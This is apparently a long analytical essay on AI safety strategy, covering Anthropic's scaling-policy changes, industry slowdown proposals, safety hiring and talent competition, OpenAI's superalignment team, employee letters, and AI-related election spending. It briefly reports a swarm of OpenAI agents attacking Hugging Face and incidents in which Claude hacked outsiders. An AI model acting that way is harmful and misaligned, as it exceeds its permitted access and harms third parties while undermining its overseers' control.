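| 3.0 | February 2026 | Replaces the pause commitment with safety roadmaps and risk reports | Looser on pausing, stricter on disclosure |
| 3.2 | April 2026 | Lets the Long-Term Benefit Trust request outside reviews and approve the reviewers | Stricter |

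Version 3.0 made the largest change by dropping the commitment to pause. Williams and Freund explain in *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* that the old policy combined this commitment with defined levels of capability and the safeguards each level required. Karnofsky, who led the rewrite, gives two main reasons for the change. Anthropic's leaders thought their models might well cross the next thresholds within two years. The policy would then have required protection against theft by state-backed hackers, which he thinks Anthropic could not have achieved in that time without pausing development or doing something nearly as drastic.

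Karnofsky also doubted that a pause by one company would persuade anyone else. In May 2025 Anthropic strengthened its safeguards because it could no longer make a good case that the risk from biological and chemical weapons was low. More than nine months later, after a large randomized trial, it still had no compelling evidence that the risk was high. He expects companies to spend a long time in this "grey zone", where a company that stopped work would seem to be raising a false alarm.

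OpenAI had already moved in a similar direction. The second version of its framework, from April 2025, allows it to relax its requirements if a competitor releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. METR's original 2023 proposal had also suggested an escape clause for cautious companies whose rivals rushed ahead, so OpenAI may not have got the idea from Anthropic. The third version of Google DeepMind's framework, from September 2025, became stricter in one respect by adding harmful manipulation to the dangers it tests for.

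Karnofsky hopes that other companies will make changes like those in version 3.0. Imitation will spread an improvement if he is right that the new policy works better. Otherwise, the same influence that once spread commitments to pause will help to remove them.

### Making safety cheap enough to copy

Karnofsky's preferred theory of change requires less of competitors than a pause would. He told Wiblin that a company can develop measures that reduce risk and make them cheap and practical, so that other companies are more likely to adopt them. A company at the frontier is well placed to do this because it can show that a company can use these measures and still sell a competitive product.

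Karnofsky's model is a farm animal welfare campaign in which Open Philanthropy funded advocates who asked grocers and fast food companies to pledge to buy only cage-free eggs. A small protest was often enough to win a pledge, because the change was cheap and the companies disliked bad publicity. Karnofsky estimates that companies have kept at least half of these pledges, and says the campaign is probably the foundation's most successful program.

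The comparison is a better argument for cheap measures than for founding a company. The egg campaigners worked out an affordable standard and applied pressure from outside, without running a grocery chain. METR could do the same with AI companies. Anthropic could add to this by testing a measure in a real product and showing rivals what it cost.

Karnofsky's theory also explains why companies that care little about safety might still imitate Anthropic to attract recruits, customers and good publicity. But it predicts that they will copy only the measures that require little sacrifice. Karnofsky accepts this limit, and sees no way to reach a truly low level of risk without government policy.

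### The 2026 proposals to slow down

Amodei's essay of September 12, 2026 was a test of whether a leading company could win support for expensive measures. He was worried by AI's growing role in its own development and by an attack that summer on the AI platform Hugging Face by a swarm of OpenAI's agents. He proposed three steps: each frontier company would admit embedded evaluators, companies in democracies would agree on safety standards and limits on the rate of progress, and governments would seek agreement with authoritarian states. Anthropic immediately committed to the first step.

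Berkowitz reports in *AI's most powerful CEOs hit the brakes* (2026) that three rivals, Musk, Sam Altman of OpenAI and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind, endorsed the essay or its direction within nine hours. Later that month the companies signed a voluntary accord at the White House, which, according to Amodei, recommended steps similar to embedded evaluators. An essay from outside the industry would probably not have drawn these endorsements so quickly, though the Hugging Face attack and the approaching midterm elections had also made such a response more likely.

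In his November essay, Amodei called for laws that would require risk assessments, independent testing and audits, and embedded evaluators, and would let the government block training or releases. He also proposed that companies wait 60 to 90 days before using a new model to develop the next one. *AI: Pacing 2.0* (Parekh, 2026) reports that Anthropic already waits 14 days. OpenAI's leaders published their own proposal for shared limits on the same day, and Hassabis endorsed a call for a global pact to keep humans in control of AI, as VandeHei and Allen describe in *Top AI builders are telling us plainly* (2026).

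Politicians were less receptive. President Trump rejected the September calls for regulation and spoke of a "conspiracy" to limit the technology. Curi reported in *Washington's message to AI execs* (2026) that Washington was losing patience with AI leaders by October. VandeHei and Allen found no new laws eleven weeks after the first essay. So far, Amodei's position has gained him a hearing mainly among his competitors.

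David Sacks, who co-chairs the president's council on science and technology, accuses Amodei of seeking "regulatory capture", in which companies shape rules to suit themselves. He argues that large companies can spread the fixed costs of audits and evaluators over one family of models, while the many businesses that build small custom models cannot. On the left, Noah supports regulation but opposes letting Anthropic and OpenAI design it (*There's a Right Way to Regulate AI—and a Very Wrong Way*, 2026).

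In September, Sacks dared the companies to slow down without waiting for a law and said that refusing would prove the charge. Anthropic has since accepted embedded evaluators, postponed some releases and delayed the start of training for its next model by six weeks. These steps involved some sacrifice, although a 14-day wait is far shorter than the one it wants the law to impose. A leaked Anthropic draft bill gives the charge more support. In *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*, Mowshowitz (2026) judged that the bill would have overridden so much state law that it was not clearly better than no bill.

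The endorsements also led to a lawsuit. On September 18, six days after the leaders' public statements, four paying AI subscribers sued Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and SpaceXAI, arguing that the statements amounted to an illegal agreement to slow down and give customers less for their money. Fortune's *Lawsuit claims Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google violated antitrust laws* (2026) notes that the plaintiffs do not object to companies asking for regulation or an antitrust exemption. Amodei had foreseen the problem and asked the government for a narrow waiver for safety talks, while Altman saw no need to wait for one.

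The suit shows a legal limit to the race to the top. Anthropic can admit evaluators on its own and hope that others follow, but rivals that agree to develop AI more slowly may be breaking the law, even if their reasons are good. The second of Amodei's three steps therefore depends on the government in a way the first does not.

### Commercial pressure and the cover of a good name

Andy Matuschak objected in his notes on Anthropic's 2023 essay that it never discussed anyone's incentives. He wrote that founders, investors, employees and the company itself would all have strong reasons to accelerate, and that Anthropic needed to explain why they would resist.

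In October 2026 Nathan Calvin, an AI safety advocate, listed signs that they had not resisted. Mowshowitz reproduces the list, which includes deals for $500 billion of computing power, heavy spending on using AI to speed up AI research, the loss of the pause commitment, and the draft bill. Calvin also cited a letter to Congress that attributed incidents in which Claude hacked outsiders to a misconfiguration rather than to the model's goals. Anthropic later walked the letter back.

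Amodei replied that Anthropic had made choices to its own disadvantage. It had supported California's AI safety law SB 53 when regulation was unpopular, put strict biological safeguards on its models, delayed the release of its model Mythos, clashed with the Pentagon, and declined to sell to Chinese companies. He admitted that Anthropic could have handled the letter and the draft bill better, but called the computing deals and the AI research ordinary business. They are ordinary for a company that must stay at the frontier, and this worries Matuschak because nearly any commercial decision can count as part of the mission once the strategy requires a lead.

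Anthropic's reputation can also make people trust it, or the industry, more than the facts justify. Karnofsky gives the clearest example, though he draws a different lesson from it. Anthropic could always revise its original scaling policy, and had warned that it might if competitors made no similar commitments, but many people believed the policy bound it to pause unilaterally if it could not meet its own standards. Karnofsky writes that Anthropic is responsible for this false impression. For more than two years, recruits and policymakers may have given the company credit for a firmer promise than it had made.

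His defense is that rigid promises can do harm too. A company that guesses wrong about the future may spend its effort meeting the letter of an outdated rule. This is a good reason to write flexible policies and to describe them as flexible from the beginning.

### Evidence that would separate the two accounts

Anthropic's supporters and critics can both explain why rivals publish safety policies, so more such policies will not settle much. It would be more informative if rivals copied more demanding measures. If OpenAI and Google DeepMind give embedded evaluators as much access as Anthropic does, and go beyond both the White House accord and the law, the race to the top will have produced something that Karnofsky's theory about easy measures does not predict.

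Release and training schedules could show whether Anthropic speeds up its competitors. Critics would expect competitors to release models sooner after a strong release from Anthropic and to slow down when it delays. Karnofsky would expect little change in either case. The six-week training delay is a small natural experiment, but many other things affect launch dates, so outsiders would need the companies' internal plans to learn much from it.

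Internal records could also test Amodei's account of hiring. Rivals' emails might show that managers adopted a practice because candidates had mentioned it, or that the work was already under way. The antitrust suit could reveal some of these records if it gets far enough.

The best evidence about commercial pressure would be a case in which Anthropic lost the lead because it followed its own rules. Outside reviewers can help judge such cases, as METR did in October 2026 when it agreed that the current risk from Anthropic's models was low but criticized the company's methods for showing it. The 14-day wait is one rule to watch, since it will set Anthropic back further as AI does more of the work of building its successors.

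## Jobs in AI companies and the competition for talent

Far more people can apply for a job at an AI company than can found one or join its board. A safety researcher at a frontier AI company can test models before their release, change how the company trains them, and argue with the managers who set the release schedule.

A job at an AI company is partly a positional good. Few jobs include a say in whether a model is ready for release, and each person's opinion would count for less if twenty colleagues with other priorities had the same say. Employers also compete for researchers, since someone who works full-time for Anthropic cannot also work full-time for METR or a government institute.

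A program that trains a physicist to be a safety researcher gives every employer one more person to hire, whereas a company that hires a researcher away from a nonprofit leaves the nonprofit with one fewer.

### From a first course to an employer

Newcomers often start in a university student group or an online course from BlueDot Impact, a nonprofit that teaches AI safety. Another nonprofit, 80,000 Hours, gives career advice and advertises jobs, including safety jobs at AI companies. Many would-be researchers then join a fellowship such as MATS, which pairs them with experienced mentors for about three months.

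MATS received about 2,200 applications for its summer 2026 program and made about 120 offers, or one for every 18 applicants. Fellows receive a $15,000 stipend and $12,000 of computing power. Many of their mentors work at Anthropic, Google DeepMind or OpenAI, so the fellowship also introduces them to possible employers.

According to MATS, 80 percent of the alumni who graduated before 2025 work directly on AI safety or security, and 10 percent have co-founded safety startups that are still active. MATS also found that of 36 fellows who stayed on for extra research in 2024, 61 percent were working full-time on AI safety within five months, and a third were doing independent research. In a 2024 MATS survey, three early graduates said they had gone to work on making AI more capable. Two of them worked at Anthropic on pretraining, the stage of training that gives a model most of its general abilities.

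In a 2025 alumni survey, 32 of 123 respondents credited MATS with improving their research or technical skills, 30 with strengthening their résumés, 24 with providing professional connections and 21 with a mentor's reference. The respondents chose to take part, so they are probably more successful than the average graduate. Their answers still show that MATS supplies two kinds of goods. Better skills add to what the whole field can do, while a stronger résumé mainly puts a graduate ahead of other applicants and would help little if every applicant had been through MATS.

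Training can also produce more researchers than anyone will hire. Some people who finished BlueDot's course a few years ago complained that they had expected a clear path into research and found none. If the number of jobs stays fixed, another course only increases competition for them. Graduates who start organizations ease this problem by creating jobs, as MATS alumni did with Apollo Research, which tests models for deceptive behavior. In autumn 2026 MATS added a track for people who want to found organizations or train others.

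### How much difference one hire makes

A person who takes a safety job gets credit for all the work they do in it, though someone else would probably have done much of it. To estimate the difference a hire makes, we compare the person hired with the next-best candidate, then subtract the value of the work the person hired would have done elsewhere.

Suppose a researcher's safety work would be worth 100 points a year at an AI company and is worth 40 at her current nonprofit. The net effect of her moving to the company depends on who else would take the job there and whether the nonprofit can replace her.

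| Situation | Gain at the company | Loss at the nonprofit | Net effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| The runner-up would do work worth 85, and the nonprofit cannot replace her | 100 − 85 = 15 | 40 | −25 |
| The runner-up would do work worth 85, and the nonprofit's new hire does work worth 30 | 100 − 85 = 15 | 40 − 30 = 10 | +5 |
| The runner-up cares little about safety and would do work worth 30, and the nonprofit cannot replace her | 100 − 30 = 70 | 40 | +30 |
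| The company creates an extra post for her, and the nonprofit cannot replace her | 100 | 40 | +60 |

In the first case, she does excellent work at the company, but her move still leaves the world worse off. If the runner-up responds to the rejection by doing outside work worth 20 points that nobody would otherwise have done, the loss shrinks from 25 points to 5.

The example suggests that a move to a company does most good when the alternative candidate has different values, or when the company would hire everyone of that quality. It does least good when many similar candidates compete for a fixed number of posts. The points are correct only if all the work reduces risk. If some of it helps the company build more dangerous models faster, that harm would have to be subtracted.

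### Joe Carlsmith's move to Anthropic

Joe Carlsmith, a philosopher, spent almost seven years at Open Philanthropy, mostly studying how dangerous advanced AI might be. In November 2025 he left to help Anthropic write the document that describes how its model Claude should behave. He published a long account of his decision and devoted an unusually large part of it to the reasons against going.

Carlsmith thought that the document would matter more as AI systems gained influence and that his background suited him to the work. He also wanted a closer view of the industry he had been writing about. He acknowledged that the greatest danger may come from AI systems that disobey such a document, in which case improving its contents would not help much.

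Carlsmith then considered six objections to people like him working at AI companies. The most basic is that Anthropic may do more harm than good by intensifying the race and building dangerous systems. He guesses that it does more good, because a leading company can share evidence of danger, study frontier models and support regulation, and he thinks Anthropic is unusually likely to do these things. He feels worse about the AI industry when he imagines it without Anthropic. But he notes that a fair comparison must include what Anthropic's staff would otherwise be doing, and he distrusts any argument for the company that relies on it making crippling commercial sacrifices.

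Carlsmith also argues that a person can do good at a harmful company. A new employee will by default strengthen whatever the company already does, but some safety jobs push in a better direction. The argument is most convincing for work that the company's commercial teams would not have done anyway. His own job is a harder case, because a well-behaved model is also a better product.

Other critics think that the priority should be to slow or stop AI development, and that outsiders are better placed to demand this because companies have strong reasons to resist. Carlsmith agrees that restraint is extremely important, but replies that the extra time is useful largely because researchers can use it to learn how to make AI safe. He adds that insiders can promote restraint too, for example by showing that a model is dangerous. Both replies are reasonable, but the second depends on the company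 letting its staff share what they find.

Carlsmith's weakest answer is to the complaint that Anthropic already employs too much of the safety community's talent. He accepts that this can encourage groupthink, discourage criticism of the company, and leave the community exposed if Anthropic goes wrong. He says he is "mostly just biting the bullet", though he thinks his particular work is best done there and sees some benefit in having like-minded colleagues.

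Recent moves support the complaint. Holden Karnofsky, who once led Open Philanthropy, joined Anthropic in January 2025. In January 2026 The Cognitive Revolution's *Building & Scaling the AI Safety Research Community* introduced Arthur Conmy, a MATS mentor, as a Google DeepMind researcher, and by July he was at Anthropic. Talent capture can happen this way without anyone planning it. Each recruit can reasonably conclude that one more person at Anthropic makes little difference, while funders, governments and critics together lose many of their most experienced people.

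Another worry is that employees cannot speak freely. Carlsmith negotiated terms before he joined Anthropic. He needs the company's approval to publish anything about his work there, but he can write about other topics, including AI, if he makes clear that he speaks only for himself. He still expects colleagues, confidential information and lack of time to put some pressure on what he writes, and says that being unable to write as he wishes would be a strong reason to leave. Less prominent recruits may not get such terms.

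The job might also change what Carlsmith believes. He had already published his main views on AI risk, so he and his readers can compare his later views with them, and he plans to keep talking to people who disagree with Anthropic. His financial conflict of interest is harder to deal with, because he would receive shares in the company and would lose money if he helped persuade it to leave the race.

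Some readers urged Carlsmith to refuse the shares, since he would be helping to shape Claude's character. He decided to accept them for now, citing the good he could do by donating as well as his own freedom and family. One Anthropic employee wrote that the value of his shares hardly affected his judgment, and that his friends and social surroundings biased him more. Another reader answered that people are often unaware of what influences them. Companies could reduce the problem by paying safety staff the same total amount in cash. Carlsmith raises this option but does not settle whether it would be the best policy.

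His last concern was that people would take his move as an endorsement and trust Anthropic more than it deserves. He admits he prefers Anthropic to some of its competitors. To limit the misunderstanding, he wrote that the kind of AI Anthropic is building has at least a 10 percent chance of destroying humanity's future, and that no company has an adequate plan for making superintelligence (AI far more capable than humans) safe. Most people who hear that another well-known safety researcher has joined Anthropic won't read his essay, so they won't see these warnings.

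### A company, a nonprofit or a university

Nicholas Carlini, who studies attacks on machine-learning systems, faced a wider choice when he left Google DeepMind in March 2025. He could join Anthropic, start a security nonprofit that several funders were interested in, or apply for a university post. Carlini (2025), in *Career Update*, gives three reasons for choosing Anthropic:

- He could influence the design of large models before their release.
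- He was better at doing technical work himself than at advising others, which a nonprofit or university job would require.
- He could leave Anthropic after two months without harming anyone, whereas a nonprofit or academic job would need a commitment of two or three years.

The third reason is uncertainty. Carlini committed to Anthropic for only one year because he thought AI was changing too quickly to plan further ahead. A job that is easy to leave is valuable in those conditions, although the nonprofit he might have founded could have created jobs for other people.

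Carlini left DeepMind because its leadership had made it harder to publish his research. He thinks companies should share what they learn about security because all of them need to be safe, and he believed Anthropic agreed. He therefore planned to use a scarce job to produce a public good. The plan depended on assurances from Anthropic that he suspected other applicants might not get.

### OpenAI's superalignment team

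Carlsmith and Carlini both expected a job at a frontier company to give them influence. OpenAI's superalignment team was a test of that expectation under seemingly good conditions. OpenAI formed the team in July 2023 to work out how people could control AI much smarter than themselves. Ilya Sutskever, OpenAI's chief scientist and a co-founder, and Jan Leike, its head of alignment, led the team.

In *Introducing Superalignment*, OpenAI publicly committed "20% of the compute we've secured to date" over four years to the Superalignment team's work. Less than a year later, both of the team's leaders resigned, and OpenAI disbanded the team of about 25 people.

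*OpenAI promised 20% of its computing power* (Kahn, 2024) cites six people familiar with the team who said it never received anything close to that share. Company leaders repeatedly turned down the team's requests for more chips. When Leike left, he wrote that his team had been "sailing against the wind" and that safety had "taken a backseat to shiny products".

The promise was so vague that Leike had little to hold OpenAI to, and it is hard to prove that the company broke it. One of Kahn's sources said the team never learned whether OpenAI meant 20 percent each year, 5 percent a year for four years, or very little until the final year. OpenAI had also promised the computing power to the problem rather than to the team, and expected other teams to contribute. When the superalignment team closed, more than three of the four years remained.

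Sutskever's standing in the company seems to have mattered more. He had voted to dismiss Sam Altman in November 2023 and never returned to work after Altman's reinstatement. Five sources said that the shortage of computing power then got worse, and that the team had lost the only member with enough political capital to argue for its share. Another source said the shortage had existed from the beginning. If so, even a co-founder's support was not enough to get the team the computing power OpenAI had announced.

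OpenAI said it had moved the researchers into its wider research organization. Holmes, in *Why OpenAI's Safety Reorg Might Actually Be a Good Idea*, took this explanation more seriously than many critics did, but agreed that the critics had reason to doubt it. Safety researchers who work alongside the people building a model may notice problems earlier than a separate team would. But they may also find it harder to protect their time and computing power from the next product launch.

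Former employees had reason to keep quiet about such disputes. If departing staff criticized OpenAI, their exit agreements allowed the company to take back shares they had already earned. Altman said he had not known about the provision, that OpenAI had never used it, and that the company was removing it. The threat could still have silenced people who had no way of knowing this.

The departures continued through the summer. Fortune (2024) lists eight more, including the researchers Jan Hendrik Kirchner, Steven Bills and Todor Markov and the co-founder John Schulman. Two years later Leike, Kirchner, Bills and Markov were all working at Anthropic, and Schulman was chief scientist of another AI company, Thinking Machines. OpenAI lost experienced staff, but many of them stayed in the industry and strengthened its competitors. OpenAI still employs alignment researchers, as one would expect from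 the replaceability argument, but it is harder to tell whether they have as much influence as the people who left.

When Leike resigned, he told the employees who remained that they could "ship" a change in the company's culture and that he was counting on them (quoted in Goldman, 2024).

### The July 2026 letter

On July 28, 2026, more than 1,100 employees of competing AI companies published a joint statement, "Pacing the Frontier". They warned that AI might soon automate AI research and advance faster than people could understand or control. They asked the US government to support an international effort to build the tools needed to "deliberately pace the frontier of automated AI development". They did not yet ask any company to slow down (Nolan, 2026, *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta*).

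*Pacing the Frontier* (akrolsmir, 2026) has a copy of the list saved that day, with 1,134 signatures, including 533 from Anthropic, 330 from OpenAI, 191 from Google and 62 from Meta. Carlsmith, Leike and the three former OpenAI researchers who had followed Leike to Anthropic all signed. Mowshowitz, in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*, quotes an estimate that the signatories made up almost 10 percent of Anthropic's staff, about 3 percent of OpenAI's and 2 percent of Google DeepMind's.

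The signatories' jobs gave the statement much of its force. Outside groups had asked for similar preparations for years, but this request came from people who were building the technology and competing with one another. Tyler Johnston, who runs a watchdog group called the Midas Project, told Nolan it was striking that bitter rivals agreed on this.

It is less clear whether the employees changed their employers' minds. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, signed the statement, as did the chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta, and Anthropic and OpenAI endorsed it within about a day. A week earlier, OpenAI had disclosed that its agents had broken into Hugging Face. According to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026), Altman said the attack had forced the company to pause training, and later suggested that the world might have to pace AI development.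 OpenAI's leaders may have been reacting to the same events as its staff. Nearly a quarter of the signatories in the saved copy were anonymous, so some employees may have thought it risky to sign even this mild statement.

The organizers got so many signatures partly by writing a text that people with different views could sign. Micah Carroll of OpenAI commented that the world might urgently need a coordinated slowdown or even an indefinite ban, while a colleague who also signed opposed stopping. Mowshowitz thinks the organizers struck about the best possible balance between strong wording and broad support. Nate Soares of MIRI thought they had still understated the danger. He complained that readers could take "emerging risks" to mean incidents like the recent hack, while many signatories had human extinction in mind.

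Politicians soon asked for more than the employees had requested. In a September letter published by the New York State Assembly (2026), the lead sponsors of three state AI safety laws called on the companies to work together on pacing AI development. Amodei proposed his own plan for a slowdown about a week later. The employees' statement may have made both the letter and the plan easier to put forward, but the Hugging Face attack gave lawmakers and executives a separate reason to act.

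An earlier letter in 2026 was a harder test of employee influence. TechRadar's *Hundreds of Google and OpenAI employees sign open letter* reports that nearly a thousand people urged the two companies to resist US military pressure to loosen limits on the use of their AI. Anthropic had ruled out the use of its models for mass surveillance inside the United States and for weapons that operate without human control, and OpenAI and Google were reportedly negotiating to accept the arrangement Anthropic had rejected. The employees were asking their own employers to risk losing business. Endorsing the July statement did not require Anthropic or OpenAI to take that risk.

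## Access to governments and elections

A government can require every AI company to take precautions that would put a single company at a disadvantage if it took them alone. Safety groups try to influence governments by placing people in government jobs, by lobbying and spending on elections, and by explaining AI to officials and the public.

Published explanations are close to a public good, while a job in a congressional office or a seat in Congress is positional. Lobbying mixes the two, because a lobbyist may bring a sound analysis that anyone could use but has to compete for a senator's time. Campaign money is almost entirely positional, since only one candidate can win and each side's spending matters mainly relative to the other's.

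### Placing people in government

The Horizon Institute for Public Service, a nonprofit founded in 2022, pays fellows who specialize in AI and other new technologies to work in congressional offices, federal agencies and think tanks. Open Philanthropy provided much of its early funding. Congress employs few technical experts, so an office that takes a fellow gets help it could not easily afford. The fellow gets experience and contacts that can lead to a permanent government job.

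In October 2023, Politico reported that Horizon was paying more than a dozen AI fellows in Washington, and that some were already involved in negotiations over AI legislation. The article stressed Open Philanthropy's ties to OpenAI and Anthropic. Critics feared that the fellows would draw Congress toward remote catastrophes and licensing rules that suited the leading companies, and away from present harms such as algorithmic discrimination. Horizon replied that its program did not pursue particular policies or select fellows for believing in long-term risks. It also says that its funders have no part in choosing or placing fellows.

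If that is right, no donor was giving the fellows instructions. But a program that gets much of its money from one community may still send people who share that community's worries. Host offices limit this influence because they assign the fellows' work and can ignore their advice. Safety funders also had competition. That December, Politico reported that Google, Microsoft, OpenAI and other companies were helping to pay for AI fellows in Senate offices through an older program run by the American Association for the Advancement of Science.

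Outsiders can rarely trace a clause in a bill to one member of staff, so little is publicly known about what individual fellows achieved. More is known about RAND, a research organization that received more than $15 million from Open Philanthropy in 2023. According to Politico, RAND helped draft President Biden's 2023 executive order on AI, which required companies to report to the government on their most powerful models. President Trump revoked the order in January 2025.

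Safety researchers have also taken senior government posts. In 2023 Britain chose Ian Hogarth, an investor who had publicly warned against a race to "God-like AI", to chair the taskforce that became its AI Safety Institute (now the AI Security Institute). The institute hired experienced researchers from AI companies, including Geoffrey Irving, who had worked at OpenAI and Google DeepMind. In April 2024 the US Commerce Department appointed Paul Christiano as head of AI safety at its new institute. VentureBeat had reported that some staff at the institute's parent agency objected to him because of his links to effective altruism.

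Late in 2024 the two institutes jointly tested new models from Anthropic and OpenAI before release and published their findings, so anyone could read the work of people who held scarce jobs. But the institutes needed the companies' consent, because neither institute had the legal power to demand access to a model or block its release.

### Two campaign networks

A super PAC is a committee that can raise and spend unlimited sums on US elections as long as it does not coordinate with candidates. The largest AI network of this kind, Leading the Future, started in August 2025. It supports light regulation and a single national standard that would override state laws. *Here's how the candidates backed by AI super PACs fared* (Sataua, 2026) reports that the investors Marc Andreessen and Ben Horowitz gave it $25 million each, and that OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, and his wife Anna gave another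 $25 million. The committee told NOTUS (2026) that it and its affiliates had raised $125 million in the second half of 2025.

Leading the Future copied Fairshake, a super PAC from the cryptocurrency industry. *AI Tried to Buy the Midterms* (Sledge, 2026) describes the method, which is to build a huge fund, use it to punish candidates who favor strict rules, and reward allies in both parties. The fund can influence politicians it never targets if they fear being targeted.

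Public First began a few months later as a counterweight and campaigns for stronger safeguards. Two former congressmen, Democrat Brad Carson and Republican Chris Stewart, each lead the arm for their own party. In February 2026 Anthropic announced a $20 million gift to an affiliated nonprofit, Public First Action (WYSU, 2026). Dario Amodei personally gave the network $1 million. Sledge reports that Anthropic has given the nonprofit millions of dollars on the condition that none of it goes to elections. Such a condition has limited effect, because the group can still save its other donors' money for campaigns. Citation Needed, a newsletter that tracks technology companies' political spending, lists Anthropic as the network's chief funder.

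Voters learned little about AI from the ads this money bought. *Inside the Secretive World of Campaign Ads Funded by AI Super PACs* (Koltai, 2026) examined more than 300 online campaigns. One ad praised a Utah Democrat for having "fought back against MAGA", while another called a Texas Republican a "MAGA warrior".

### The primary in New York's 12th district

Alex Bores, a member of the New York State Assembly, co-wrote the RAISE Act, the state's safety law for the largest AI developers. When he ran for Congress in Manhattan, Leading the Future spent more than $8.1 million against him and Public First spent about $15 million for him. *Anthropic and OpenAI waged a $27 million proxy war* (Rogelberg, 2026) puts the support for Bores at $19 million, which includes spending by other safety-minded groups. Total outside spending passed $40 million, making this the most expensive House primary of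 the cycle. On June 23, Bores lost the Democratic primary to Micah Lasher, who won with 39 percent of the vote.

It is hard to credit or blame either network for the result. Lasher was the favorite from the start, and Michael Bloomberg, the former mayor, put $10 million behind him. Lasher had also campaigned on AI safety, and after winning he pledged to pursue the same AI rules as Bores. He told the two companies behind the spending that he would not be "taking my cues from either of you".

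The value of getting one's own candidate into a seat, like that of taking a job at an AI company, depends on who would otherwise hold it. If Lasher keeps his pledge, Public First could have gained at most a more expert and committed ally in a seat whose holder would have supported regulation anyway. Leading the Future spent its $8.1 million exchanging one supporter of regulation for another.

Both networks also wanted to impress other politicians. Adam Kovacevich, who runs the technology trade group Chamber of Progress, told Rogelberg that Leading the Future wanted lawmakers to expect an attack if they pushed for AI rules without the industry's input. Public First wanted lawmakers who pushed for such rules to expect help. These reputations are positional goods, because a lawmaker who trusts Public First to protect him has less reason to fear Leading the Future. Bores's defeat established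 neither reputation, but it probably hurt Public First more, because that network had spent more and had hoped to boast of electing a champion.

*OpenAI workers ditched their boss' politics for Anthropic's* (Pho and Waldron, 2026) found that OpenAI's top-donating employees gave hundreds of thousands of dollars to Bores and groups that backed him, while the company's president was helping to fund the campaign against him. Anthropic's employees gave in line with their chief executive. The largest donors may not be typical of OpenAI's staff, but their gifts are evidence that people can work for a company and still fund opposition to its leaders' politics.

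### The November results

AI super PACs spent $79 million on 68 House and Senate seats in the 2026 cycle, according to a count that Sataua cites. Most of the money went to primaries. Sledge found that by late October, only 5 percent of the groups' direct spending had gone to contested general-election races. The table combines figures from Sataua and from White's *Crypto and AI's $250 million election goes sideways* (2026).

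| Race | Leading the Future | Public First | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| New York 12th (Democratic primary) | $8.1 million against Alex Bores | About $15 million for Bores | Bores lost |
| South Carolina Senate | $4.8 million for Darline Graham (R), with an allied group | – | Graham lost |
| Florida 25th | $260,000 for Jared Moskowitz (D) | $857,000 for Scott Singer (R) | Moskowitz won |
| Montana 1st | $590,000 for Aaron Flint (R) | – | Flint conceded |
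| Alabama 2nd | – | $960,000 for Rhett Marques (R), in the primary | Marques lost in November |
| Colorado 8th | – | $600,000 against Gabe Evans (R) | Evans lost |
| Nebraska Senate | – | $274,000 for Pete Ricketts (R) | Ricketts won |

Public First called the results "a crushing blow to the AI industry's anti-regulatory efforts" (Stan, 2026, *AI super PACs' biggest general election bet lost in South Carolina*). But its own record in close races was mixed, and the candidates' party explains more of the results in the table than AI policy does. Democrats did very well that night, and most of the Republicans that either network backed in the closest races lost.

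The networks' overall win rates are also a poor measure of influence. White points out that industry PACs often give small sums to candidates who are almost certain to win, which earns goodwill and makes the PAC look powerful. In 2024, for example, 82 percent of the candidates endorsed by the advocacy group Stand With Crypto already had at least a 75 percent chance of winning.

Voters' views of AI limited what either side's spending could achieve. In a survey that Rogelberg describes, AI ranked only 29th among 39 issues in importance to voters, although it had risen faster than any other. When people voted directly on AI data centers in November, they rejected them in 40 of 41 local and state ballot measures. Graham's opponent in South Carolina, Annie Andrews, nicknamed her "Data Center Darline", so the industry's money may have lost Graham votes. Sam Altman said in October that AI money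 in politics was clearly not working. Leading the Future still has just over $20 million.

### The Trahan-Obernolte draft

While the networks fought over seats, safety groups were deciding what to ask of the sitting Congress. On June 4, 2026, Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, and Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, published a 269-page draft of the Great American Artificial Intelligence Act. Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026) describes its terms. The draft would have required AI developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue to publish plans for managing catastrophic risks, which it defined as risks of killing or injuring more than 50 people or causing over $1 billion in damage. Violations of the safety rules could have cost a company up to $1 million a day. In exchange, the draft would have preempted, or overridden, state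 laws on AI model development for three years.

Prominent safety groups opposed the trade. Carson, who is also president of the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI), called preemption a "generational mistake". Brendan Steinhauser of the Alliance for Secure AI praised the draft's attention to catastrophic risk and loss of control, but thought it offered too little to justify overriding the states. Axios' *Trahan faces progressive pushback over federal AI regulation plan* (2026) reported that Trahan also faced resistance at home. In mid-June, 203 legislators from 42 states wrote to Congress against preemption. Two state senators led the effort in collaboration with ARI (Office of Senator Michael Moore's *203 Legislators Announce Opposition to Proposed AI Regulation Moratorium Policy* (2026)).

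ARI also bought advertisements in Trahan's district. MASSterList, a Massachusetts politics newsletter, put the cost in six figures and mocked the content. One ad moved from footage of 1960s civil rights marches to the claim that Trahan was siding with "AI oligarchs", and another played "Amazing Grace" under grim headlines. The policy analyst Anton Leicht objects in *The Flood* that the ads ignored what the draft would have done for safety. ARI has a partial excuse, because it announced the campaign three days before the draft came out. According to *ARI Launches Massachusetts Ad Campaign Urging Rep. Trahan to Oppose Preemption*, which MacKenzie wrote for the group, Trahan had by then said publicly only that she was working on a bill that would override a broad range of state laws.

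Leicht liked the draft but admits it would probably have failed anyway. He worries more about the lesson for other politicians. Lawmakers who care about AI safety but disagree with the main groups on privacy, labor or state powers have now seen what may happen if they propose a compromise.

The groups that opposed the draft were betting that a better offer would come. In July Obernolte introduced a successor, the FRONTIER Act, with Trahan as a cosponsor, which still aimed to replace differing state rules with uniform national standards (Ripon Advance's *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI* (2026)). By December 4 Trahan had a revised version that left stronger state laws in place, according to *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026). The text had improved from these groups' point of view, but Obernolte had not signed on to it,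 and Trahan had lost the Republican partner who made the original deal possible.

### One campaign or many

Leicht draws a broader argument from the draft and the New York race. Many employees of AI companies will soon have fortunes to spend as their employers go public, but only a handful of safety groups in Washington are ready to take political donations. He expects much of the money to be wasted if it goes through those few groups.

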